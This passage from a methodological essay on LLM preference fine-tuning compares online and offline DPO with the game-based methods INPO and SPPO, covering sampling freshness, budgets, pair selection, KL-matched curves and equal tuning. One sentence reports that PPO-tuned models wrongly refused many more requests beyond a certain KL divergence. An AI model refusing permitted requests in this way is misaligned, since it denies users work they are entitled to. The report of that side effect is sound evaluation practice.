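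Replacing IPO with a loss that only imitates the winner of each pair still left a gap between online and offline training on two of three tasks. But shuffled online data worked about as well as online training with this loss, so the timing of the data no longer mattered much. With larger policies, of 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly, while the gap between online training and shuffled online data narrowed much faster on two of three tasks.

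### When fresh samples help, and when they don't

At about the same time, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) asked in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* which tasks need on-policy data. In their main experiments, they sample B responses at a time and train on them in small batches of fixed size. If each update uses 64 responses, then with B = 64 every update uses samples from the current policy, while with B = 256 the fourth update uses samples that are three updates old.

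The first experiment used a toy bandit problem with a known reward function, in which each answer is a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. In one version the starting policy rarely produced the best tokens, and in the other it often did. Fresher samples sped up learning in both versions, but stale samples did much less damage when the starting policy often produced the best tokens.

The language-model tasks repeat this contrast using response length. When shorter was better, the ideal responses were unlike the starting model's, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did better with fresher samples. Fresher samples also helped when the preference data were skewed towards very short responses, but they made almost no difference when the ideal length was the dataset's average of 203. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated human preferences, a 1.4-billion-parameter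 model again scored lower with staler samples.

Training repeatedly on the same samples did less harm than one might expect. PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, probably because it excludes samples that have become too unlikely under the current policy. A method that trains the model to imitate the best of several samples improved with a second pass but got worse with many.

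Tajwar and colleagues also varied the use of negative examples, meaning whether the loss lowers the probability of bad responses or only raises that of good ones. In offline training, DPO beat imitation of the preferred responses on both tasks where shorter was better, but had no advantage when the target was the average length. It also beat imitation on AlpacaFarm and, with a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, a larger preference dataset. In the bandit, an imitation method matched IPO once a penalty on bad responses was added.

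Their theoretical explanation compares two ways of moving a policy p towards a target q. Imitation changes the log-probability of a response in proportion to q − p. Reinforcement learning, which they group with negative examples, changes it in proportion to p · [log(q/p) + KL(p ‖ q)]. If two responses each have p = 0.3 and their targets are 0.5 and 0.01, a step of size η widens the gap between their log-probabilities by 0.49η under imitation and by 0.3 · log 50 · η, or 1.17η, under reinforcement learning. If each has p = 0.05 instead, the reinforcement learning figure drops to 0.20η and imitation is faster. So reinforcement learning has the advantage for responses the policy already gives fairly often.

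Tajwar and colleagues found that on-policy sampling and pushing down losing responses worked well together. With the loss unchanged, on-policy DPO converged faster than offline DPO and to a better policy on both short-response tasks, and on-policy IPO beat offline IPO in both bandits. DPO, IPO, INPO and SPPO all push down losing responses, so this won't confound a comparison among them, though it would confound a comparison with plain imitation. The study assumed that a reward function explains the preferences and left game-based methods to future work.

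### How often the data need refreshing

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the refresh rate. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and copied the current weights into the model that generates responses after every 1, 5, 10 or 100 training steps, or never. For open-ended instructions, a fixed reward model scored the samples, and the best and worst samples formed a pair. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. The AlpacaEval columns show length-controlled win rates under two versions of the judge.

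| Steps between refreshes | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4-1106 as judge | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o as judge | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 47.4 |
| Never refreshed | 53.2 | 39.4 | 53.7 |
| 100 | Unstable | Unstable | 58.9 |
| 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 57.2 |
| 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | Not reported |
| 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 58.7 |

Refreshing at every step added 29.9 or 23.4 points on AlpacaEval, depending on the judge, and refreshing every ten steps gave more than 90% of that gain. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 scored the two schedules within a point of each other, but GPT-4o scored refreshing at every step 7.4 points higher. The differences in mathematics were smaller, and the standard errors of one to two points on Math500 don't include variation between training runs.

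The instruction results isolate fresh sampling better, because every DPO run there kept the starting model as its reference policy. In mathematics, the refreshed runs also updated the reference policy, unlike the offline run. They needed to because online DPO with a fixed reference tended to collapse into very short answers.

Even the instruction runs may confound the effect of fresh sampling with the effect of repeating training pairs. They used 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps of 32 prompts each, so each prompt came up about 48 times. A run that refreshes its data every ten steps gets a new pair each time, but if the offline run stored one pair per prompt, it trained on that pair up to 48 times. An offline run with 48 pairs per prompt, all sampled from the starting model in advance, would separate the two effects.

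The kind of oracle matters most for the game-theoretic question. Neither the reward model nor the answer-checking program can produce cyclic preferences, so a gain of 20 to 30 points on a standard benchmark does not require them. Changing the loss had a smaller effect here. GRPO, an online method that uses the reward scores directly, scored 7.9 points below online DPO under one judge and 3.7 points below under the other, though its penalty strength was also different.

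Large gains from iterative training also appear in applied work, though usually more than one thing changes at once. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer counselling clients. Its win rate against GPT-4o was 72.9% after offline DPO and 87.0% after iterative DPO. But the source of the labels also changed. GPT-4o scored the offline responses, which came from 20 other models, while a trained reward model labelled the iterative pairs.

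### Why would new samples add anything?

In these experiments, a model trained on the old comparisons often labels the new samples, which adds no new information about anyone's preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* by proving that if reward models and policies can express the same set of score functions and optimisation is perfect, then fitting a reward model and optimising against it gives the same policy as offline DPO.

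In an experiment that trained Pythia models to summarise posts, online DPO outperformed offline DPO across three random seeds, with the same settings and number of steps for both. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and a reward model fitted to the offline data picked the best and worst. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples simply make optimisation easier.

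Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy sampling is valuable in itself. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why it helps. They propose that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and the policy then learns that rule from the new samples. As support, they report that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several samples about as well as one the same size as the policy. They claim only that their experiments failed to refute the idea.

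One of their experiments helps to reconcile the two papers. When the offline pairs already came from the starting model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners, one round of online DPO from that model matched offline DPO. A round that started from the offline-trained policy still improved that policy. These results are consistent with the explanation that fresh sampling first helps by training the model on responses like its own, and later helps by updating those responses as the policy changes.

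### The bar for a game objective

Write S for a method's score. A game-based method's lead over offline DPO then splits into two parts:

S(game) − S(offline DPO) = [S(iterative DPO) − S(offline DPO)] + [S(game) − S(iterative DPO)].

The first bracket measures the effect of iterative training, so only the second can show a benefit from the game-based method. In Lanchantin and colleagues' first column, a game-based method would have to beat 83.1, rather than 53.2, to show that benefit. Even then, the second bracket would include the effects of the link function and the other differences between the losses.

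Researchers should measure the gain from fresh sampling in their own setup rather than take it from another paper, because it is close to zero when good responses resemble the starting model's and very large in other cases. The baseline needs the same starting model, prompts, oracle and refresh schedule as the game-based method. Comparing three rounds of self-play with DPO refreshed every ten steps would favour DPO. If the game-based method refreshed more often than its baseline, the benefit of fresher samples would look like an advantage of the game.

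### Swapping the data

Even with equal schedules, two methods soon train on different data, because each samples from its own policy. A better loss produces a better policy, which then supplies better pairs. A data swap tries to separate the loss from the data it generates:

1. Run iterative DPO and the game-based method from the same starting model, and save every pair with its label and its place in the sequence.
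2. Train a new copy of the starting model with the DPO loss on the game run's pairs, in the saved order.
3. Train another copy with the game-based loss on the DPO run's pairs, also in order.
4. Evaluate all four policies in the same way.

Suppose the scores come out as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Pairs from the DPO run | Pairs from the game run |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 30 | 29 |
| Game-based loss | 31 | 38 |

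The complete game-based method leads by 8 points. Someone who ran only step 2 would find that the game-based loss leads by 9 points on the game run's pairs, and would credit the loss with more than the whole lead. Someone who ran only step 3 would find an advantage of 1 point. Both comparisons are skewed because swapped data are off-policy for the method that receives them, which handicaps DPO in the top right cell and the game-based loss in the bottom left.

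The two-way swap lets us estimate this handicap. Let L be the true advantage of the game-based loss, and let c be the drop in performance from training on another policy's samples. If the drop is the same in both directions, the first comparison measures L + c = 9 and the second measures L − c = 1, so L is 5 and c is 4. The better data account for the remaining 3 points of the lead.

The assumption that learning passively hurts both methods equally is a strong one. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, shuffling the online data hurt IPO badly on most tasks but hardly affected the loss that imitates winners, so the harm clearly depends on the loss. Four scores aren't enough to determine the harm to each method separately. A partial remedy is to train each method on saved data from a second run of the same method with a different random seed. Any drop in score then comes from learning passively,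 since the loss is the same. This drop is probably smaller than the one caused by swapping data between methods, because two runs of the same method should stay more similar than runs of different methods.

Swapping the pairs creates a further problem for game-based losses because it also changes the opponent. On DPO's data, INPO trains against DPO's policies instead of its own, which removes the self-play that the experiment is meant to evaluate. A poor result in the bottom left cell could come from the off-policy data or from the lack of self-play.

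In the first round, both methods sample from the same starting model, so one set of pairs is on-policy for both. INPO's two reference policies are also identical in that round, so its loss reduces to IPO and a comparison with DPO tests only the link function. Later in training, researchers can again use one set of on-policy pairs for both methods by sampling the pairs from a single checkpoint and training a copy of it with each loss for one round. But both copies face the same opponent, so this test can't show what happens when the opponent changes over many rounds.

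## Which budgets and settings have to be equal?

To test what happens over many rounds, researchers have to let each method collect its own data. The data will then differ between methods, so researchers can only hold fixed the budgets and rules for collecting it. If a budget or rule also differs, it can give one method an advantage that looks like an effect of the game objective.

| Quantity | What can go wrong if it differs |
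|---|---|
| Prompts | The method with fewer prompts sees less variety, or repeats prompts and overfits |
| Responses per prompt | The best of a larger sample is better, so the training pairs differ in quality |
| Oracle queries | More verdicts make the labels less noisy |
| Pairs kept after filtering | The number of training steps and the mix of prompts both change |
| Gradient steps | Longer training usually moves the policy further |
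| Rounds | More rounds mean fresher responses and more changes of opponent |
| Distance from the starting model | One policy may have passed its peak while the other is still improving |
| Tuning effort | A wider search finds better settings, and also luckier scores |
| Checkpoint selection | The best of many saved policies scores higher partly by chance |

Filtering is the easiest of these to overlook. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues compare the best and worst responses again and discard the pair if the supposed best loses. If that removed a fifth of 20,000 prompts, a round with batches of 128 would have 125 gradient steps instead of 156. Adding prompts would restore the number of steps but not the original mix of prompts. With a transitive, noise-free oracle, the best response always beats the worst, so the filter only removes prompts where the verdicts are tied, noisy or cyclic.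 A game objective should help most on the cyclic ones.

### Eleven comparisons or twenty-eight

Suppose every method samples eight responses per prompt. INPO uses only the best and the worst, which Zhang and colleagues find with a knockout tournament. Four matches divide the responses into four winners and four losers. Three more matches among the winners find the best response, and three among the losers find the worst. A final check brings the total to 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11 comparisons.

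SPPO needs a win rate for each response, which Wu and colleagues estimate by comparing the sampled responses with one another. Comparing every pair of K responses takes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, or 28 for eight responses. A knockout takes 3K/2 − 1 if K is a power of two. With four responses, the totals are close, at 6 for every pair and 5 for a knockout, but with sixteen they are 120 and 23.

So two methods that use these procedures can't have the same prompts, responses per prompt and queries all at once. The table shows the options for a round with 20,000 prompts.

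| Design | Prompts | Responses | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout among 8 | 20,000 | 160,000 | 220,000 |
| All pairs among 8, matched on responses | 20,000 | 160,000 | 560,000 |
| All pairs among 8, matched on queries | 7,857 | 62,856 | 219,996 |
| All pairs among 5, roughly matched on queries | 20,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

These are different experiments. Matching on responses gives SPPO two and a half times as many verdicts, so a win for SPPO could come from better labels. Matching on queries with fewer prompts cuts SPPO's prompts by 61%, so a loss could come from less varied prompts. With five responses per prompt, the number Wu and colleagues used, SPPO keeps all the prompts, but its best response to each is weaker on average. If quality is normally distributed, the best of five averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.42 for the best of eight. Each win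 rate is also estimated from four opponents instead of seven, which raises its standard error for an average response from about 0.19 to 0.25 when each verdict is a win or a loss.

The right choice depends on the question.

| Question | Keep equal | Let differ |
|---|---|---|
| Does the game-based update work better? | Prompts, responses, verdicts, pair selection, steps and rounds | Penalty strength and learning rate, each tuned |
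| Which method makes better use of costly labels? | Oracle queries | Prompts and responses |
| Which method gives the best model for the money? | Total cost of sampling, labelling, training and tuning | Everything else |

For the first question, the cleanest design collects all 28 verdicts for both methods. INPO then trains on the responses with the highest and lowest win rates, and SPPO uses the win rates themselves. INPO doesn't need 17 of those verdicts, but collecting them rules out labelling as an explanation for any difference in results. It also avoids relying on a knockout, whose winner has faced only three or four of its seven rivals and, if preferences are cyclic, may lose to all those it hasn't faced.

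### What does training on the best and worst optimise?

INPO's derivation requires both responses in a pair to be independent draws from the current policy π_t, but the worst of eight responses is not a typical draw.

The effect can be worked out for an oracle that always prefers the better response. Describe each response by its percentile u, the share of π_t's responses that it beats. Let f(u) be the amount that training adds to the log-probability of such a response, relative to INPO's mixture of reference policies. If the best of n samples is at percentile u and the worst at v, the expected loss is

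∫∫_{u>v} n(n − 1)(u − v)^(n−2) · [f(u) − f(v) − 1/(2η)]² dv du.

The factor in front of the bracket is the probability density of drawing that best and that worst. For n = 2 it is constant, and the minimiser is f(u) = (u − ½)/η, the win rate that INPO is supposed to learn. For n = 8 it is 56(u − v)⁶, which gives almost no weight to pairs of similar quality. Setting the derivative with respect to each f(u) to zero gives

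[n u^(n−1) + n(1 − u)^(n−1)] f(u) = ∫ n(n − 1)|u − v|^(n−2) f(v) dv + [n u^(n−1) − n(1 − u)^(n−1)]/(2η).

Solving this for n = 8 gives the last column below, in units of 1/η. Values below the median mirror those above it, with a minus sign.

| Percentile of the response | Random pairs | Best and worst of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 60 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
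| 95 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Training on the best and worst of eight responses turns the win rate into something close to a step function. Responses clearly above the median all gain about the same amount, and those clearly below it all lose that amount, because every pair has the same target and the best of eight is nearly always in the top half and the worst in the bottom half. A policy trained this way mostly learns to avoid below-median responses, and hardly learns to prefer an excellent response to a good one until later rounds raise the median. The gap between the best and worst possible responses is also only about half as large as with random pairs, so the same η gives a different size of update.

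A real model would probably smooth out the step, because it can't adjust each response separately and its labels are noisy. It also has little data about ordinary responses, since the middle half of π_t's responses supplies only 10% of those in best-and-worst pairs.

Selecting best-and-worst pairs affects DPO differently. Under a Bradley-Terry oracle, DPO still recovers the true rewards, but only if a fresh verdict decides each winner. If the verdicts used to select a pair also label it, the selected best response always wins, so the fitted reward gap grows until training stops. Comparing INPO with iterative DPO on these pairs therefore tests both losses outside the conditions their derivations assume, though in different ways.

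A control would take little extra work because the four opening matches of the knockout are already pairs of independent draws. Researchers could train each method once on one opening match per prompt and once on best-and-worst pairs, with the same number of steps in all four runs. If INPO led only with best-and-worst pairs, its derivation could not explain the lead.

Pair selection can change scores by more than most claimed differences between losses. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and trained with DPO on 21 different combinations of reward levels. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two below gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Pairing the same high response with one only one standard deviation above the mean gave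 34.6%. The usual best-and-worst rule scored about 3 points below the top result, and it stopped helping or did harm as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200. This is weaker evidence against using the rule with eight samples, because the best of eight is typically only 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.7 for the best of 200.

### Comparing methods along a curve

Methods trained with the same penalty setting can end up at different distances from the starting model. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) trained DPO and three variants with identical hyperparameters, but their KL divergences from the reference policy differed. Distance matters because, according to *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the rise and fall in win rate that Tang and colleagues observed is common among methods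 of this kind. Side effects can also grow with distance. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) tuned its PPO runs to stay below a divergence of 6 because the model wrongly refused many more requests beyond that point.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedy as a plot of reward or win rate against KL divergence, like the one Tang and colleagues used. Researchers train each method at several penalty strengths and plot each trained policy as a point. A policy's KL divergence is the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over responses sampled from that policy. π_ref has to be the same starting model for every method, even if a method updates its own reference during training. The highest points at each KL divergence form a method's curve, and researchers compare the curves at equal KL divergence.

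Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derived the highest possible win rate against the starting model at each distance from it, assuming the better response always wins. The policy that achieves this win rate is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(c · u(y)), where u(y) is the percentile of response y under the starting model and c sets the distance. Since u(y) is also y's win rate against the starting model, this policy is INPO's ideal first update with c = 1/η.

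A single setting can mislead. Suppose the starting model's rewards are normally distributed. Reward maximisation then shifts the mean reward by m standard deviations, at a KL divergence of m²/2, and the trained model beats the starting model with probability Φ(m/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| KL divergence | Win rate after the ideal game-based first round | Win rate after reward maximisation |
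|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| 1.2 | 88.9% | 86.3% |

At equal distance, reward maximisation trails by one to three points, but it would seem to lead by 9 if the game-based run stopped at 0.5 and the reward-based run at 1.2. The game-based update has a small lead at equal distance because the vertical axis shows the win rate against the starting model, which the first round maximises. This lead is not evidence about cycles, because preferences in the example are perfectly transitive. If the axis showed average reward, reward maximisation would lead at every distance. The evaluation should therefore use opponents that neither method trained against, and also report average reward when a reward function exists.

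Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting model and returns the best, adds a useful reference point to the plot without any training. Gui and colleagues give its win rate as n/(n + 1) and its KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, so for n = 8 it wins 88.9% of the time at a divergence of 1.20. That win rate is within a tenth of a percentage point of the highest possible at that divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that both formulas are only upper bounds. If the starting model has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however many samples are drawn. The formulas are close when every response is improbable, as is usual for long answers.

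### Equal tuning

To draw these curves, researchers have to train each method at many settings, and the settings have large effects. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with DPO while varying the learning rate and β. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best model would beat the worst in 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's total improvement over its starting model was 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before training.

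Good settings also failed to transfer between datasets. When Mahadik and colleagues replaced the preference dataset, the best setting from the old data was the worst of the nine they tried on the new data, for both the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) fixes each model's hyperparameters across all datasets to keep the comparison consistent, but identical settings can favour the dataset or method they happen to suit. *Pre-DPO* (2025) instead ran a separate two-stage search for each method and found that its own method generally needed a larger β than DPO.

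Researchers often tune hyperparameters only for the new method. *InCo-DPO* (2025) used settings recommended in earlier work for the on-policy baseline but searched over learning rates for the proposed method. Some of the proposed method's advantage may come from that search.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) give the best example of equal tuning in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They compared eight losses on the same offline data, searching at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. Two of the losses originally had no β, and adding and tuning one raised their length-controlled win rates by 3.5 and 8.3 points on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers concluded that, after tuning, the other losses did about as well as DPO or worse.

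The remaining difference was between losses that control only the gap between two responses and losses that set a separate target for each response. On Arena-Hard, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 19.0 to 21.5% with the four gap-based losses and 13.5 to 17.3% with the other four. Cal-DPO, one of the weaker four, combines a DPO-style loss with a term that has the same form as SPPO's loss for a single pair. It scored 15.2%, compared with 19.0% for DPO. This counts against the idea that SPPO's separate targets are an advantage in themselves. But Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not carry over to iterative training, and SPPO also uses graded win rates.

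Equal tuning means giving each method the same number of runs, though the grids can differ. DPO and INPO need different ranges because their penalties have different effects, and a range should be extended if the best value is at its edge. Extra runs give a method a lead even when nothing else differs. Suppose that all settings are equally good and each score has an independent error of 1.2 points, about the standard error that Gorbatovski and colleagues report for plain win rates of 8-billion-parameter models on AlpacaEval 2.0. On average, the best of 24 runs will then score about 2.3 points above the true value, the best of five about 1.4 points above it, and a baseline run only once no higher than it. Choosing settings on one set of prompts and reporting scores on another removes the part of this inflation that comes from the choice of test prompts.

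Many evaluations are even noisier. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a DPO variant with a fixed margin won 52.2% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on 224 prompts (interval 45.8% to 58.7%). All the runs in that comparison used the same random seed, so the interval does not include variation between training runs. Mahadik and colleagues also trained each setting only once.

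Full searches take a lot of compute for iterative methods, since every setting has to go through every round. Short runs can eliminate some settings early. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of settings after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. That result comes from offline DPO, though, and a setting that looks best after one round of self-play may move the policy too far by the third.

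The rule for choosing a checkpoint should be fixed in advance and give each method the same number of candidates. Training loss can't be the criterion, because the DPO and INPO losses are on different scales. Even within DPO, validation loss was a poor guide to chat quality. On a scale from 0 for the best available setting to 1 for the worst, the settings with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.62 across the five model sizes. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest validation loss was the worst one available.

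## What does a comparison with the same preference oracle show?

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared iterative DPO with INPO while keeping many of these quantities equal. They trained both from the same starting model, with the same prompts and the same preference oracle, then repeated both runs with a different oracle. Four of their AlpacaEval scores appeared earlier as an example of interactions. Their other benchmarks, baselines and ablations help narrow down where INPO's lead comes from.

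### INPO against iterative DPO

Zhang and colleagues took most of their materials from *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a detailed recipe for iterative DPO. They started from a Llama-3-8B model that Dong's team had fine-tuned on instructions but not on preferences. They trained it for three rounds, each with about 20,000 new prompts and eight responses per prompt.

Dong and colleagues had also trained both oracles, a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model. SPPO needs win rates, so Zhang and colleagues ran it only with the preference model. AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled.

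| | Oracle | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

Subtracting the rows gives the effect of each change.

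| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO's lead with the reward model | 9.3 | 10.5 | 0.05 |
| INPO's lead with the preference model | 14.1 | 8.2 | 0.14 |
| Interaction | +4.8 | −2.3 | +0.09 |

The first row matters most. With a reward model as the oracle, INPO still led by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval and 10.5 on Arena-Hard. A reward model's preferences can't be cyclic, so INPO's ability to handle cyclic preferences can't explain that lead.

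Handling cycles could still help when the preference model supplies the labels. If it does, INPO's lead should grow when the preference model replaces the reward model. The lead grew by half on AlpacaEval, from 9.3 to 14.1 points, but shrank by about a fifth on Arena-Hard. Both changes keep their signs when the win rates are converted to log-odds, so the disagreement between the benchmarks isn't an artefact of measuring in percentage points, though sampling error could account for either change. If whatever produced the 9.3-point lead works equally well with both oracles, about two thirds of INPO's 14.1-point lead on AlpacaEval and all of its lead on Arena-Hard have nothing to do with cycles.

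AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are poorly suited to detecting the benefit of a Nash policy because both compare every model with fixed answers from a version of GPT-4, and a win rate against fixed answers is an ordinary reward. In the three-response game from earlier, b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. If the benchmark's fixed answer is b, a policy that always gives c scores 90% and the Nash policy scores 50%. Yet an opponent who always gives a would beat the always-c policy 80% of the time and the Nash policy only half the time. Leads of 8 to 14 points on these benchmarks therefore show that GPT-4 prefers INPO's answers more often, but they provide little evidence about the equilibrium.

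SPPO's scores are also evidence against the game objective as the common cause. With the same preference model, SPPO beat iterative DPO by 4.3 points on AlpacaEval and trailed it by 0.4 on Arena-Hard. INPO beat SPPO by 9.8 points on AlpacaEval and 8.6 on Arena-Hard, although both methods seek a Nash policy. INPO's KL penalty explains little of this gap. Without the penalty, INPO has the same ideal update as SPPO apart from the step size, and it still scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval and 36.5 on Arena-Hard, 8.8 and 7.3 points above SPPO. That difference must come from the form of the loss, the choice of training pairs, the tuning or chance.

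### The baseline's reference policy

Iterative DPO and INPO differ in their reference policies as well as their losses, and the reference policy also varies among iterative DPO methods. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes a basic version in which each round's policy becomes the next round's reference. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) mentions variants that refresh the reference during training or use earlier policies.

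INPO's baseline follows Dong and colleagues instead. They start each round from the latest model but keep the original fine-tuned model as the reference throughout, with a penalty strength β of 0.1. The training command in their code, *online rlhf*, also passes the original model as the reference. INPO itself uses a mixture as its reference, with a weight of one third on the original model and two thirds on the latest model.

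Zhang and colleagues' run without the KL penalty, which removes the starting model from the mixture, bears on this, but only partly.

| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| INPO, reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 |
| Same, without KL penalty | 35.4 | 33.6 |
| INPO, preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 |
| Same, without KL penalty | 41.6 | 36.5 |

Without the penalty, INPO still leads iterative DPO by at least 6.9 points, so the extra pull towards the starting model isn't the main source of its lead. The main source could be the part of the reference that changes during training, since both versions of INPO have it and the baseline doesn't. Testing this would require running either INPO with only the starting model as its reference or iterative DPO with INPO's mixture as its reference, and Zhang and colleagues did neither.

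### Was iterative DPO at its best?

Zhang and colleagues tried η at 0.1, 0.01, 0.0075, 0.005 and 0.002 for INPO and chose 0.005, but they report no search for iterative DPO. Picking the best of five settings adds about 1.4 points by luck, which can't explain a 9-point lead, but a β poorly suited to the baseline might. Zhang and colleagues also don't say which oracle or benchmark they used to choose η. If they used AlpacaEval with the preference model, the search favoured the cell that makes the interaction positive.

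The published settings imply that the two losses respond very differently to the gap between the log-ratios of the winner and the loser. INPO's loss has a target gap of 1/(2η), which is 100 when η is 0.005. DPO's loss has no target, but its slope flattens as the gap grows. The table shows the slope of each loss with respect to the gap, as a share of its initial value. These figures apply to the first round, when both methods measure the gap from the starting model.

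| Gap reached | DPO, β = 0.1 | INPO, η = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 54% | 90% |
| 30 | 9% | 70% |
| 50 | 1% | 50% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 0 |

The difference widens in later rounds because the two methods use different reference policies. Suppose the first round increased the log-probability gap between good and bad responses of some kind by 30. On a new pair of that kind, iterative DPO still measures the full increase of 30 from the starting model, so its gradient begins the second round at 9% of its initial size. INPO counts only a third of the increase, or 10, so its gradient begins at 90%.

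This makes it likely that INPO moved further from the starting model in the same number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues don't report the distances, so their results can't show whether INPO is better at equal KL divergence or only scored higher because it moved further. Common optimisers also rescale gradients, so the percentages don't translate directly into distance. A distant target doesn't guarantee a high score either. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used SPPO's official settings and list a value equivalent to η = 0.001. At that value, SPPO's target for a response that always wins is 500, yet SPPO scored well below INPO.

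Dong and colleagues' own results give another reason to suspect the baseline. Their iterative DPO model scored 31.3 on AlpacaEval and 29.1 on Arena-Hard, 3.0 and 4.9 points above Zhang and colleagues' run with a reward model. The improvement over the starting model differs even more:

| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Starting model | After iterative DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 10.2 | 31.3 | 21.1 |
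| Zhang and colleagues | 16.0 | 28.3 | 12.3 |

The two teams' scores for the starting model are so far apart that they can't have evaluated in exactly the same way. Dong and colleagues also found that another configuration of the AlpacaEval judge raised their model's score from 31.3 to 37.2, so the comparison is rough. The learning rate is one possible cause of the weaker result. Zhang and colleagues cite both *RLHF Workflow* and *online rlhf* as the basis for their baseline, but *RLHF Workflow* gives a peak of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which INPO used, while the example command in *online rlhf* uses 2 × 10⁻⁷.

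Dong and colleagues mention that they could reach 44.84 on AlpacaEval, above INPO's best score, and 35.7 on Arena-Hard, below it. They link such results to certain starting checkpoints and more passes over the data, and chose not to present that model because its performance on academic benchmarks dropped significantly. INPO had no such drop, so if it did move further, it did so without obvious damage. Its average over six academic benchmarks was 60.0, compared with 58.8 for iterative DPO and 55.5 for the starting model. Nearly all of its advantage over iterative DPO came from a test of following explicit instructions and a test of avoiding common falsehoods. On the other four, the two methods were within a point of each other.

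### A better starting model shrinks the lead

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences.

| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.8 | 21.2 |
| Iterative DPO | 35.4 | 37.1 |
| SPPO | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| INPO | 41.8 | 42.5 |

When training started from a model that had already gone through RLHF, INPO's lead over iterative DPO fell to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval and 5.4 on Arena-Hard. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a model has less room to improve. But on AlpacaEval, the lead shrank mainly because the baseline improved. In the preference-model runs, switching from the first starting model to this better one raised iterative DPO's final score from 28.5 to 35.4, while INPO's slipped from 42.6 to 41.8.

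That is the pattern to expect if iterative DPO stays close to its starting model and INPO doesn't, because a method that stays close depends heavily on where it starts. The pattern is weaker on Arena-Hard, where both methods benefited, by 7.5 and 4.7 points. Running iterative DPO at smaller values of β would test this explanation directly and require only a few more runs of a method that Zhang and colleagues had already set up.

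### What else changes with the oracle?

The preference model helped INPO on all three benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence for general preferences, which don't rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption. However, the two oracles also differ in accuracy. Dong and colleagues tested both on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known correct choices.

| Accuracy on RewardBench | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
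|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Preference model | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

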